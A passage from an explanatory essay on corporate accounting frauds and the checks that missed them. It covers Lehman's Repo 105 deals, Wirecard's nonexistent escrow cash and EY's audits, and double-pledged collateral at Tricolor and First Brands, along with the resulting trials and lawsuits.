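| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

From mid-2007, investors and rating agencies pressed investment banks to reduce their leverage. Lehman could have sold property assets, but only at a loss, and low sale prices would have cast doubt on the values of the assets it kept. Lehman paid more for Repo 105 than for ordinary repos with much the same lenders, and Martin Kelly, its financial controller, told Valukas that the only purpose of Repo 105 was to shrink the balance sheet. Ten days before the May quarter ended, one trader wrote that "anything that moves is getting 105'd".

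### What the lawyers and the auditor checked

Lehman could not find an American law firm that would call the deals true sales under US law. Linklaters, a London firm, gave an opinion that they were true sales under English law, so Lehman's American businesses passed their bonds to its London affiliate, which carried out the deals. ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says* notes that there was no suggestion that Linklaters had broken UK law. Even if Linklaters was right about English law, its opinion did not settle whether Lehman's accounts gave American investors a fair picture.

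Ernst & Young, the auditor, had known about Repo 105 for years. William Schlich, its lead partner on the audit, told Valukas that the firm had become "comfortable" with Lehman's accounting policy. But it had reviewed the policy only in theory, without considering the amount or timing of the deals. Lehman gave the auditor a list of its balance sheet adjustments in August 2007 and again in November. Both versions contained Repo 105 figures only up to February 2007, and Schlich did not know whether anyone had asked for newer ones. Ernst & Young had noted in its papers that Lehman usually regarded a change of 0.1 in net leverage as material, and Repo 105 changed it by at least 1.7.

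Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, also received a direct warning. Matthew Lee, a senior vice president in Lehman's finance division, wrote to senior managers in May 2008 about possible accounting violations. On 12 June he told Ernst & Young about $50 billion of Repo 105 deals. According to an extract from Valukas's report in the blog post *not again* (2010), the auditor met the board's audit committee the next day and did not pass on what Lee had said. Directors told Valukas that the committee had asked to hear about all of Lee's allegations.

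According to The Economist (2010), Ernst & Young replied that Lehman's reporting followed accounting principles, and Richard Fuld, the chief executive, said he had not known about the deals. Valukas did not decide whether the deals met the accounting standard on sales, because he thought Lehman's reports could be misleading either way. Lehman knew it would have to repay tens of billions of dollars within days, yet it stated in its published notes that it treated repos as loans.

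Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to bring a negligence claim against the auditor, Ernst & Young. That is a lower standard than finding the firm negligent. Ernst & Young later settled before trial with investors for $99 million and with New York's attorney general for $10 million.

Rating agencies, regulators and several directors said they would have wanted to know about Repo 105. But Henry Kaufman, an economist on Lehman's board, did not think $50 billion was significant, even if it changed net leverage by about two points.

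### Why known dates invite preparation

Lehman's internal records show how closely the deals followed the calendar in 2008:

| Date | Repo 105 outstanding |
|---|---|
| 15 February | $24.2 billion |
| 22 February | $31.0 billion |
| 28 February | $40.0 billion |
| 29 February (quarter end) | $49.1 billion |
| 12 March | $26.7 billion |
| 14 March | $12.8 billion |
| 30 April | $24.7 billion |
| 30 May (last working day of the quarter) | $50.4 billion |

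Managers had set rules to limit these swings, but Lehman did not follow them. Deals outstanding at any time were supposed to be about 80% of the month-end amount, and the month-end amount was not supposed to exceed 120% of the daily average. Edward Grieb, a former financial controller, said the rules were meant to ensure that the deals had a legitimate business purpose, but Valukas thought they were meant to avoid attention.

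A company that knows its balance sheet date in advance can prepare for it cheaply. If hiding $50 billion costs 0.5% a year more than ordinary borrowing, hiding it for a whole quarter costs about $62 million, but hiding it for eight days costs about $5.5 million. If companies reported every six months, as the SEC has proposed to allow, they would need to pay for this only twice a year.

Regulators could make such preparation harder by choosing a past date at random and asking for that day's figures. Lehman could easily have supplied them, since its staff already produced daily balance sheet reports. Regulators could also require quarterly averages, because hiding $50 billion for eight days of a 91-day quarter lowers the average balance by only $4.4 billion. Neither method would have revealed the Repo 105 deals that Lehman kept open all quarter, because it recorded those as sales every day.

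In September 2010 the SEC proposed that companies disclose their average and maximum short-term borrowing for each period. A decade later it had not adopted the rule.

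## Wirecard, 2015 to 2020: false evidence from third parties

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in September 2018. In June 2020 it announced that its auditor could not confirm that €1.9 billion of its cash existed, and it filed for insolvency a week later. The auditor, the German firm of EY (Ernst & Young), had approved the accounts for about a decade.

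Wirecard's false evidence came from more convincing sources than that at McKesson & Robbins, where one brother typed the letters of suppliers that were only mailing addresses. Wirecard's partner companies appeared in official registers, its trustee was a real firm, and in 2020 the paperwork carried the names of two large banks. An auditor who checked only whether these parties existed would have found nothing wrong.

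### Profits that stayed with a trustee

Wirecard's basic business was acquiring, which means collecting card payments for merchants. When a shopper buys €100 of shoes online, the acquirer gets the money from the shopper's bank, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. If the shoes never arrive, the acquirer may have to refund the shopper. Acquirers need a license. Wirecard said that where it had none, partner companies processed payments for merchants it referred to them. It called this third-party acquiring (TPA). The three main partners were Al Alam in Dubai, PayEasy in the Philippines and Senjo in Singapore.

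KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), which Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned, describes how the profits entered the books. Suppose a merchant pays €5 in fees on a €100 sale and the partner keeps €1.50 for its work:

1. Wirecard records revenue of €5 and a cost of €1.50.
2. The partner owes Wirecard the other €3.50, which Wirecard records as a receivable.
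3. The partner pays the €3.50 into an escrow account, which a trustee manages for Wirecard.
4. Wirecard replaces the receivable with €3.50 of cash.

Most companies would want the money in step 3 sent to their own bank. Wirecard said that it had promised to cover its partners' losses from refunds and card-network fines, and that the deposits were security for this promise. KPMG found that the deposits grew roughly in line with the revenue from the partners.

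This gave auditors a commercial reason why a very profitable business sent little cash back to headquarters, the same oddity that had bothered McKesson's treasurer. It would also have suited anyone inventing sales, because a security deposit can stay in place for as long as the business continues, whereas an unpaid receivable looks worse every year.

In April 2019 the Financial Times reported on an internal Wirecard spreadsheet in which these three partners accounted for €541 million of revenue in 2016, just over half the group's total. They also accounted for €290 million of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, or 95%, which implies that the rest of the business earned only about €15 million. KPMG later found in Wirecard's books that the subsidiaries dealing with the partners had earned most of the group's operating profit from 2016 to 2018, though it warned that their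 share depended on how Wirecard divided central costs.

The fees were also surprisingly high. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary recorded €58 million of commission on €1.3 billion of payments through one partner in 2017, or 4.4% of the payments. The newspaper asked where Wirecard found merchants willing to pay so much.

### Who supplied each document

KPMG worked on the case from the end of October 2019 until 24 April 2020. To trace a sale from beginning to end, it needed evidence about four parties:

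| Party | What KPMG needed to know | Evidence for 2016 to 2018 | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Did it exist and take the card payments? | No contracts with the partners and no transaction data | Nobody |
| Partner | Did it process the payments and owe Wirecard a share? | Quarterly statements, balance confirmations and screenshots from its systems | The partner, with minutes of its meetings with Wirecard |
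| Trustee | Did it receive the money? | Balance confirmations | The trustee |
| Bank | Was the money in the accounts? | No statements or confirmations | Nobody |

KPMG had many documents from the partners and the trustee, whose honesty was in question, but none from the merchants or the banks. The evidence for about €1 billion of payments into escrow was the trustee's confirmations. Another €85 million had supposedly gone from two partners to accounts at Wirecard Bank, and KPMG could trace these payments on bank statements.

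So bank statements supported less than 8% of the money, and the bank that issued them belonged to Wirecard. Even a genuine deposit from a partner showed only that the partner had money to send, not that the money came from merchants' fees. Similarly, McKesson's auditors could once trace real deposits that the Musicas had funded with the company's own cash.

The trustee's letters agreed with the partners' statements, but as at McKesson, agreement is weak evidence if one person arranged both. Suppose the trustee and a partner would each issue a false confirmation one time in twenty. Both confirmations would be false one time in 400 if the two decided independently, but one time in twenty if one person arranged both, in which case the second confirmation adds no evidence.

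Wirecard's own controls did not add an independent source of evidence either. Accountants at headquarters relied on checks by the subsidiaries, whose staff compared each partner's statement with figures on the same partner's payment platform and accepted differences of up to 5%. They also compared the figures with Wirecard's sales forecasts. Nobody checked the commission rates against the contracts.

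KPMG tried to do so. It could fully or partly verify the calculations behind about 75% of the revenue, and it tested the plausibility of another 12% using average rates. But this kind of test only shows whether someone applied an agreed rate to a stated volume of payments, so revenue calculated from an invented volume can still pass.

Some of the documents arrived suspiciously late. On 22 April 2020, KPMG received a batch of pricing contracts it had not seen before, two days before it stopped accepting evidence. The next day EY supplied minutes of meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017, although Wirecard had told KPMG there were no formal minutes for those years. The minutes may have been genuine, since an auditor's files can contain papers that a badly organized client has lost, but KPMG did not have time to check. Nearly everything it received was an electronic copy, and Wirecard's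 management board never signed the final letter in which KPMG had asked it to vouch for the information.

The trustee should have worried an auditor most. KPMG received no accounts for the trustee firm and no evidence that Wirecard had ever assessed its reliability. The trustee ended its relationship with Wirecard in the last quarter of 2019, around the time KPMG began work, and stopped answering inquiries. It recommended a law firm as its successor. The board resolution appointing the successor was dated 20 February 2020, about three months after the change.

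### No evidence either way

KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. It blamed weaknesses in Wirecard's organization and, above all, the partners' unwillingness to cooperate fully.

Wirecard received KPMG's report in the early hours of 28 April and issued a statement before the stock market opened. Wirecard (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence for the allegations of false accounts, and nothing that would require the company to correct its accounts for those years. KPMG had been unable to test the main allegation, but readers could easily take the statement to mean that it had cleared the company.

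Wirecard defended its reading at more length five days later in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020). The company argued that an annual audit uses samples to look for material errors, while a forensic investigation follows every detail. By the standard of an annual audit, it said, the revenue was confirmed. It added that every forensic investigation ends with phrases such as "neither confirmed nor disproved".

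Forensic work usually goes further than an audit, and KPMG said that it sometimes applied higher standards of evidence. But the bank statement at issue covered €1 billion, which was far above any sensible materiality threshold, and confirming cash with a bank is one of an auditor's most ordinary tasks. KPMG also reached firm conclusions where it had suitable evidence, as with the €85 million.

The company made two other claims that sounded stronger than they were:

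- KPMG had proved the existence of 97% of the customers. But it had worked from a list for 2019 that Wirecard supplied, and the customers in McKesson's false sales had been real companies too.
- KPMG had examined more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 and found no discrepancies. KPMG itself called this an interim result and refused to draw conclusions about earlier years from it.

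An investor could have learned more from the missing bank statements. Suppose she first put the chance of fraud at 20%. She thinks that after six months of trying, an honest company eager to clear its name would have only a 5% chance of failing to produce statements for €1 billion, while a dishonest one would have a 90% chance. Once she hears the statements are missing, she should raise the chance of fraud to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. Her starting figures are guesses, but a finding that neither confirms nor refutes a company's claims can still be strong evidence when the company should be able to settle the question. Wirecard's shares fell by about a quarter on the day of its announcement.

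### What EY had accepted

EY faced the same gap every year and approved the accounts anyway. In its opinions for 2017 and 2018, it had named the partner business as a key audit matter, an area needing particular attention. After the collapse, the Financial Times reported that for at least three years EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held the escrow money to confirm the balances. It had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

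The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up a committee of inquiry and appointed Martin Wambach, an auditor at the firm Rödl & Partner, to lead an examination of EY's working papers. The committee kept his 2021 report confidential, but the newspaper Handelsblatt published it that November. Wambach's team found that EY had missed or failed to pursue signs of fraud, had not fully applied professional standards, and had relied on managers' spoken assurances on important questions. EY had also accepted the trustee's confirmations of the escrow accounts without getting evidence from the bank.

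In 2016 an EY employee also warned the firm of possible fraud by Wirecard managers in India and an attempt to bribe an auditor there, according to the Financial Times. EY's forensic specialists investigated the allegations, but the audit team continued to issue clean opinions.

EY replies that it was the victim of an elaborate, organized deception by several parties in different countries, and that even a thorough audit may fail to uncover such collusion. The argument has some force because, under the auditing standards, an auditor can do everything properly and still believe a false confirmation. In 2025 a Singapore court jailed the trustee's director for falsifying letters about escrow balances.

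But the deception EY describes does not explain why it did not ask the bank whether the money was there. Collusion excuses an auditor who asks the right outsider and is lied to. From 2016 to 2018 EY did not ask the bank, the one outsider that would have known, so nobody knows whether the fraudsters could have arranged a false answer. Price Waterhouse had made a similar defense over McKesson, but by EY's time bank confirmation was long established.

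### The banks answer

By early 2020 the escrow money had supposedly moved to the Philippines, where a Manila lawyer now acted as trustee. The accounts were said to be at BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, two of the country's largest banks.

This time KPMG received two bank confirmations, addressed to EY and dated 16 and 17 March 2020, that named Wirecard companies as the beneficiaries of the money. KPMG did not accept them as conclusive. It wanted confirmation directly from the neutral offices at each bank that normally handled such requests, and the pandemic had delayed that confirmation.

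KPMG was right to care which office replied. A letter can come from a real bank and still be false if the person who signed it was bribed, or had no authority to confirm the balance. In June, EY took the question to the banks' senior management and learned that the documents were false. Events then moved quickly:

| Date in June 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | Wirecard announces that EY cannot find sufficient evidence of €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet |
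| 19 June | Markus Braun resigns as chief executive |
| 21 June | The Philippine central bank says that none of the money appears to have entered the country's financial system |
| 22 June | Wirecard says that the money probably does not exist |
| 25 June | Wirecard files for insolvency |

Both banks said publicly that Wirecard was not a client, and they linked the false papers to junior employees. This supports EY's argument that a bank confirmation would not automatically have exposed the fraud, since a branch employee could have signed one in an earlier year too. But the fraudsters would have found it much harder to control a bank's head office, and an auditor can choose which office to ask without telling the client in advance.

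Another good test would have been for EY to insist that Wirecard transfer a few hundred million euros from escrow to an account at an unconnected German bank, because no letter could have substituted for the money.

### How reporters got further with less access

The Financial Times had no right to see Wirecard's accounts and could not force anyone to talk to it. Its reporter Dan McCrum began questioning the company's figures in 2015, and short sellers published more serious accusations in 2016. Wirecard denied them, and its share price continued to rise.

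The Financial Times's breakthrough came from Pav Gill, Wirecard's senior lawyer for Asia. In spring 2018 a whistleblower warned Wirecard's compliance department that the company's Singapore staff had overstated revenue, backdated contracts and engaged in round-tripping, sending money around a circle of companies so that it came back looking like income. Gill brought in an outside law firm, whose early findings supported the suspicion of forgery. After the company forced him out, his mother contacted journalists, and he gave the newspaper a large collection of internal emails and documents.

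The newspaper published its first article on the Singapore allegations on 30 January 2019. Wirecard responded in March with a summary of the law firm's final report, which it said found no round-tripping or corruption. Wirecard was still citing that summary in its defense more than a year later.

Reporters then visited addresses in the Philippines. One supposed partner's address was a retired seaman's family home, and PayEasy shared its office with a bus company. Reporters also had internal records listing 34 important customers that supposedly passed about €350 million of payments a month to one partner in Dubai. They tried to contact all 34. Several said they had never heard of the partner, and others had already closed. The newspaper published these findings and the supporting documents in October 2019, and the supervisory board hired KPMG soon afterward.

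EY could have called the same merchants, and it had far better access to Wirecard than the reporters did. It mostly used that access to collect documents from the company and its partners, while the reporters looked for people who had no reason to support a false account. A merchant who had never heard of its supposed payment processor could contradict those documents, even if they were all consistent with each other.

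The Financial Times still could not prove that the money was missing. One of its sources said that revenue recorded at the Dubai subsidiary never passed through its bank accounts, but the newspaper could not make a bank confirm this. Investors in 2019 had to choose whether to believe anonymous sources or the auditor who had signed the accounts, and the German authorities supported the company.

### Regulators who protected the company

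BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, saw the Financial Times articles as a possible attack on the market. On 18 February 2019 it banned investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard for two months, its first such ban for a single company. Munich prosecutors had passed on Wirecard's claim that journalists were trying to extort money from the company. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times reporters and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the reporters in September 2020.

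BaFin had some reason to investigate the trading, because people had sold the shares short before critical articles appeared, and spreading false rumors to profit from a falling price is a crime. But the allegations could be true even if someone was trading on them, and BaFin acted against the critics before anyone had properly checked the accounts. By banning short selling, BaFin also discouraged the investors with the strongest financial motive to check, and signaled to other investors that the state did not believe the short sellers.

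Nobody was clearly responsible for checking the accounts. Under a two-stage system, a private body called the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) examined companies' statements first. It had a small staff and no power to force a company to cooperate. BaFin could take over if a company refused to cooperate or if BaFin seriously doubted FREP's work. In February 2019 BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's half-yearly accounts for 2018. FREP had not reported any error 16 months later, when Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion was missing.

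The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the European Union, reviewed this system in November 2020. It found that BaFin and FREP understood their roles in cases of suspected accounting fraud differently. Strict confidentiality rules limited what they could tell each other, so BaFin could not properly judge whether FREP's examination was good enough. ESMA also faulted FREP for too little skepticism and for not adequately addressing the allegations in the press.

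Some of the criticism concerned BaFin's independence. BaFin reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before taking action, and ESMA thought this increased the risk of political influence. BaFin also knew too little about which of its employees held Wirecard shares.

The review covered only the supervision of financial reports, not the ban on short selling. Assessing the ban would have been awkward for ESMA anyway, because it had issued an opinion supporting the ban in February 2019.

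Each overseer relied on another check. BaFin waited for FREP, investors trusted EY and BaFin, and EY trusted the trustee. Enron's directors had similarly relied on officers and auditors. Germany abolished the two-stage system at the start of 2022 and gave BaFin direct responsibility for examining accounts, with wider powers to search premises and question witnesses.

### Penalties and claims against EY

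In April 2023, APAS, the German authority that supervises auditors, found that EY had breached its professional duties in auditing Wirecard. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The firm's fine was small compared with the missing €1.9 billion. The ban probably hurt EY more than the fine did, although the firm could keep its existing clients.

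About 50,000 Wirecard shareholders filed claims of roughly €8.5 billion against the insolvent company, whose estate held only €650 million (Fiedler, *BGH*, 2025). Even the whole estate would cover less than eight cents per euro claimed. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that the shareholders could not claim as ordinary creditors. They will probably get nothing from the estate (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess in München*, 2026).

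Thousands of investors hoped to pursue EY, which is still solvent, through a model case, a German procedure in which one court decides the questions that many similar lawsuits share. The case concerns Wirecard's accounts for 2014 to 2018, and the lead claimant is a bank employee from Hesse who lost half a million euros. But in February 2025 Bavaria's highest court ruled that claims against EY could not be part of the model case. The procedure covered false information given to the capital market, and Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts with EY's opinion attached.

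The Federal Court of Justice rejected the investors' appeals in a decision reported in October 2026. More than 1,000 other investors had appealed alongside the lead claimant, according to Knauth's *Bundesgerichtshof* (2026). The court did not decide whether EY had audited Wirecard properly. Investors can still sue EY for breaching its duties as an auditor, but only outside the model case.

The investors' lawyers welcomed the defeat and now want to resume the many individual lawsuits that courts had suspended while the model case was pending, as *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports. Parliament has changed the model case procedure so that it expressly includes audit opinions. But the court applied the version in force until July 2024, so the change came too late for Wirecard's investors, as the law firm Heuking (2025) had warned it might.

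Wirecard's insolvency administrator has been more successful. On 11 December 2025, the same court largely upheld his demand for information from EY (Bundesgerichtshof, *Urteil III ZR 438/23*, 2025). EY must answer his questions and let him see its files on Wirecard, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. Those files could help establish whether EY was deceived by good forgeries or ignored clear warnings.

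### The Munich trial

Braun has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 with Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai subsidiary, and Stephan von Erffa, who was deputy finance chief and head of accounting. Prosecutors accuse them of inflating the accounts with invented partner business and using the false figures to borrow money. The 2022 charges were false accounting, market manipulation, breach of trust and organized fraud, and prosecutors put the lenders' losses at about €3.1 billion. Bellenhaus has admitted taking part and is the prosecution's main witness.

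Braun denies the charges and says that Jan Marsalek, the former chief operating officer, deceived him. Marsalek, who ran Wirecard's business with the partners, fled in June 2020 and has not appeared in court. Knauth reports that the parties at the trial accept that someone at Wirecard stole or invented billions, but dispute who committed the fraud.

In September 2026 the judges cast serious doubt on Braun's claim to be a victim, and a long prison sentence began to look more likely, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Their view was provisional, and the court has not convicted him. dpa's *Wirecard* (2026) reports more than 300 days of hearings so far. Prosecutors have yet to request sentences, and Braun plans to speak for a whole day in his own defense, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). The court expects to rule on 14 January 2027.

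## Tricolor and First Brands, 2025: the same collateral pledged to several lenders

The American companies Tricolor and First Brands filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 after borrowing billions of dollars against assets that, according to prosecutors, they had pledged more than once or made up. Tricolor sold used cars to people with poor credit and lent them the money to pay. First Brands made replacement car parts such as filters, brakes and wipers.

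Double pledging means offering one asset as security to several lenders without telling them about the other pledges. It can take less forgery than Wirecard's escrow accounts did, because the asset may be real. A customer who owes the borrower $100 can truthfully confirm the debt to every lender that asks.

Executives at both companies have admitted fraud. The two founders deny committing fraud and have not yet stood trial, so the claims against them remain allegations.

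### One invoice, three lenders

Suppose a parts maker sells $100 of filters to a chain of garages, which has 90 days to pay. The parts maker wants cash sooner, so it sells the invoice to a factor, a lender that buys unpaid invoices. To keep the numbers simple, the factor pays the full $100. The parts maker then sells the same invoice to two more factors, and each does its own checks:

| Question | Check | What each factor finds |
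|---|---|---|
| Does the debt exist? | Ask the garages | They owe $100 |
| Did the goods arrive? | Read the delivery note | They did |
| Is the transfer legally sound? | Get a lawyer's opinion on the contract | Yes, assuming the parts maker owns the invoice |
| Does anyone else have a claim? | Search the public register of lenders' claims | Other factors have filed, but filings usually don't list individual invoices |
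| Does the collateral cover the money? | Read the parts maker's collateral report | $100 against $100 |

The factors have together paid $300 for one $100 invoice. None of them would discover this by repeating its own checks, but two of them would find it in minutes by comparing lists of invoice numbers. Competing lenders do not normally share these lists.

First Brands' lenders had similar documents. BCR Publishing's *First Brands’ Evidentiary Record Cataloged, Documents Revealed* reports that the exhibits in the company's bankruptcy case include a legal opinion, a search of the public register and collateral reports. The article, written by a consultant who sells more thorough checks, points out that a complete file does not prove that an invoice exists or that only one lender has financed it.

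The parts maker can keep this going as long as the garages' payments go through it. When the garages pay their $100, it repays one factor and must raise $200 for the other two, perhaps by selling more invoices. If it pays 25% a year for that money, the $200 gap grows to about $390 in three years.

### Why First Brands' accounts told lenders little

Patrick James founded and owned First Brands. Because the company was private, it did not have to publish the annual and quarterly reports that listed companies file, so lenders depended on the information their contracts let them request. Its senior lenders regularly requested and received financial statements, but prosecutors allege that the statements were false and left out a great deal of borrowing.

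Ordinary accounting can also hide this kind of financing. A company that sells a $100 invoice to a factor for $95 records $95 of cash and a $5 cost, and removes the invoice from its assets. It may record no debt, because the customer now owes the factor. But if the invoice is false, no customer will pay, and the company owes the factor money that its balance sheet does not show. Reuters' *First Brands Bankruptcy Probe Investigating Financing Irregularities Related to Invoices* (2025) reports that such arrangements left First Brands with a shortfall of about $2.3 billion.

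*First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes another hidden source of money, similar to Enron's off-balance-sheet entities. Companies that James owned borrowed money, bought inventory from First Brands and pledged it to their lenders. Prosecutors allege that First Brands kept the same inventory on its own balance sheet, where its senior lenders already had a claim on it. The borrowed money then passed through a collections company so that it looked like customer payments when it reached First Brands.

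### Spreadsheets in place of invoices

Martin De Luca, an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported in April 2026 on how factors checked First Brands' invoices. The company's employees prepared spreadsheets by hand and uploaded them to PrimeRevenue, an online platform. The factors typically did not see the invoices or compare the spreadsheets with First Brands' database, according to Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud*. PrimeRevenue replied that it provides technology and does not verify invoices.

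First Brands also collected its customers' payments and passed money on to the factors. It could therefore repay a factor with money from newly sold invoices, and the factor would see only that the payment had arrived.

European lenders apparently did better. First Brands executives told De Luca that banks there often connected directly to a company's accounting system, and that the European teams of Citi and BBVA had turned First Brands down over concerns about its information. Many of First Brands' false invoices did not match its accounting system, so a direct connection might have exposed them, though it would not have helped with false invoices entered in the system. Investigators could find no matching sales for about $2.5 billion of the $3.0 billion of invoices sold to factors, according to Chapter11Cases' *First Brands Seeks Court Approval for Reconciliation Procedures*, an AI-written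 summary of a court filing.

Even a tiny sample should have exposed fraud on that scale, provided that the factor traced the invoices to the real sales records. If five in six invoices had no matching sale, three picked at random would all have passed only one time in 216.

One factor, Katsumi, may have made such a comparison. Marc Kirschner, an expert witness for First Brands' new managers, said in a court declaration that Katsumi found in 2023 that invoices it had bought did not match the originals. By his account, Katsumi told First Brands and went on financing its invoices for two more years. First Brands owed it more than $1.7 billion at the end. Global Trade Review's *Litigation plan against First Brands financing companies “not feasible”, court rules* reports that the judge did not rule on this claim and that opponents said Kirschner had seen only selected fragments of the evidence.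 If Kirschner is right, a lender's check worked but did not help the other lenders. A factor that discovers false invoices has a reason to keep quiet, because it may hope to get its money out before anyone else finds them.

### The auditor's defense

BDO USA audited First Brands. Funds managed by Black Diamond, an investment firm, say they relied on BDO's audits when they bought about $70 million of First Brands' senior debt. They sued BDO in April 2026, claiming it missed warning signs such as transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars to James's personal trust.

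De Luca quoted a former executive as saying that First Brands switched to BDO because it seemed less rigorous. Witnesses also told him that BDO did not directly access the company's accounting systems. Accounting Today's *First Brands creditor sues auditor BDO over missed red flags* reports that BDO calls this hearsay from people involved in the fraud and says De Luca neither interviewed its staff nor read its files. BDO maintains that its audits met professional standards, which recognize that an auditor may fail to detect collusion.

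De Luca said he needed to do more work before judging the audits. But his investigation had used up its $7 million budget, and in June 2026 the judge refused to raise it, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brand Examiner Loses Bid for More Funds in Fraud Probe* (2026).

### Loans that moved between lenders

Tricolor used its car loans as collateral in two stages. It first borrowed against them through short-term credit lines from banks including JPMorgan, Barclays and Fifth Third. Once it had made enough loans, it moved them into a trust, which sold bonds to investors and used the money to pay off the banks. A lender therefore had to know whether each loan existed and which lender held it as collateral on a given day.

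By August 2025 Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion, according to *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The bankruptcy trustee counted 31,408 double-pledged loans with a false value of $548 million and 6,960 invented loans purportedly worth $135 million, according to a lawsuit summarized in Hogan Lovells' *Colorblind?*. Prosecutors say that executives also altered the records of borrowers who had stopped paying so that their loans still qualified as collateral.

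Tricolor's lenders and investors had more checks than First Brands' factors. Court filings and press reports describe how each one allegedly failed:

| Check | What it covered | What allegedly went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to lenders several times a month | Each loan's balance, payment status and vehicle number | Executives edited the data |
| Audits of the collateral | Payment ledgers and records of which lender held each loan | Executives entered fake payments and changed the lender records |
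| A 2024 review | Loan data and collections, with a planned test for double pledging | Tricolor caused delays and the reviewer never finished that test |
| A custodian for the bonds | The original contract and title document for each loan | The custodian missed repeated and invented vehicle numbers |

The accounting firm CBIZ MHM did the 2024 review, according to InvestmentNews' *Investors sue JPMorgan, Barclays for burying fraud in $2B securities deal*. The review did not test for double pledging, but it allegedly found that Tricolor had posted nearly half of the customer payments to the wrong lender's account. That could be careless bookkeeping, but it is also what one would expect if two lenders had a claim on the same loan.

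The custodian, Wilmington Trust, had perhaps the best chance of catching double pledging. A paper loan contract has only one original, so a custodian that insists on holding it cannot honestly certify the same loan to two lenders. Octus' *Tricolor Implosion Creates First-of-Its-Kind Auto Loan Securitization Litigation With Industrywide Implications* reports that bondholders have sued Wilmington, claiming that it failed to verify the documents. An unnamed source in Green Street's *Nixed Tricolor IPO* claims that Wilmington missed the vehicle numbers.

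The SEC alleges that Tricolor's financial statements were also misleading, and that its chief financial officer, Jerome Kollar, and finance director, Ameryn Seibold, lied to auditors from at least 2022.

### The balances that did not fall

A junior analyst at Waterfall Asset Management, one of Tricolor's lenders, noticed the problem in the summer of 2025. Tricolor was reporting thousands of car loans as up to date, but their balances were not falling each month, as they would if the borrowers were making their payments.

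Seibold had changed the payment status in the spreadsheet but not the balances. According to Financial Planning's *Tricolor's Excel guy failed to fix numbers in alleged fraud*, he explained on a recorded call that he had been carrying about 8,000 written-off loans and could not reduce all their balances at once without forcing Tricolor to repay millions of dollars. Making the false figures consistent would have reduced the collateral that Tricolor was borrowing against.

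The analyst needed only two columns of a spreadsheet that Tricolor had sent to its lenders. Prosecutors say the fraud had been running for about seven years by then, so the data had probably contained usable clues for some time.

On a recorded call in August 2025, Daniel Chu, Tricolor's founder and chief executive, worried that an auditor might visit and tell them to "pull this up on your screen". That would have been another effective test, because Tricolor's internal records would not have matched what it had told lenders.

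Prospective lenders exposed the trouble at First Brands when the company tried to refinance its debt in 2025 and could not provide the financial information they wanted. Charles Moore, who took over from James, testified that he found evidence of fake invoices and double pledging within weeks of arriving, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands New CEO Says Managers Admit Firm Faked Invoices* (2025).

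### Charges and losses

| Person | Former position | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Chu | Chief executive, Tricolor | Pleaded not guilty; trial due on 25 January 2027 |
| David Goodgame | Chief operating officer, Tricolor | Pleaded guilty in June 2026 |
| Jerome Kollar | Chief financial officer, Tricolor | Pleaded guilty in December 2025 |
| Ameryn Seibold | Finance director, Tricolor | Pleaded guilty in December 2025 |
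| Patrick James | Chief executive, First Brands | Pleaded not guilty |
| Edward James, his brother | Senior executive, First Brands | Pleaded not guilty |
| Peter Brumbergs | Executive, First Brands | Pleaded guilty in January 2026 |

Goodgame first pleaded not guilty and then changed his plea (Law360, *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*). Fujisawa's *SEC Charges Former Tricolor CEO Daniel Chu, Other Executives With Fraud* gives the date of Chu's trial. Brumbergs told the court that he had falsified financial statements, inflated invoices and double-pledged collateral (Bloomberg Law, *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea*, 2026).

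Tricolor owed its largest lenders more than $900 million. It also owed bond investors more than $945 million of principal when it collapsed, according to the SEC's *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026). Investors who sued say their bonds now trade below 10% of face value.

Those investors accused JPMorgan, Barclays and Fifth Third of ignoring warnings because each new bond sale repaid the banks' own loans. The banks answered that they had lost money too, and that with so much at stake they had every reason to avoid a fraud. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in June 2026. He found that the investors had not shown that the banks were worse than negligent, according to Warrant's *Tricolor lawsuit against major banks dismissed* (2026).

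First Brands' new managers hoped to repay creditors by suing James and the companies that had financed him, and estimated the possible claims at $25 billion. In August 2026 Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan as not feasible and ordered the company into liquidation. According to BankruptcyData, the company would have needed to win about $1.9 billion to $2.0 billion in those lawsuits just to pay in full the creditors who rank first, such as those owed for the costs of the bankruptcy.

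### Controlling the cash

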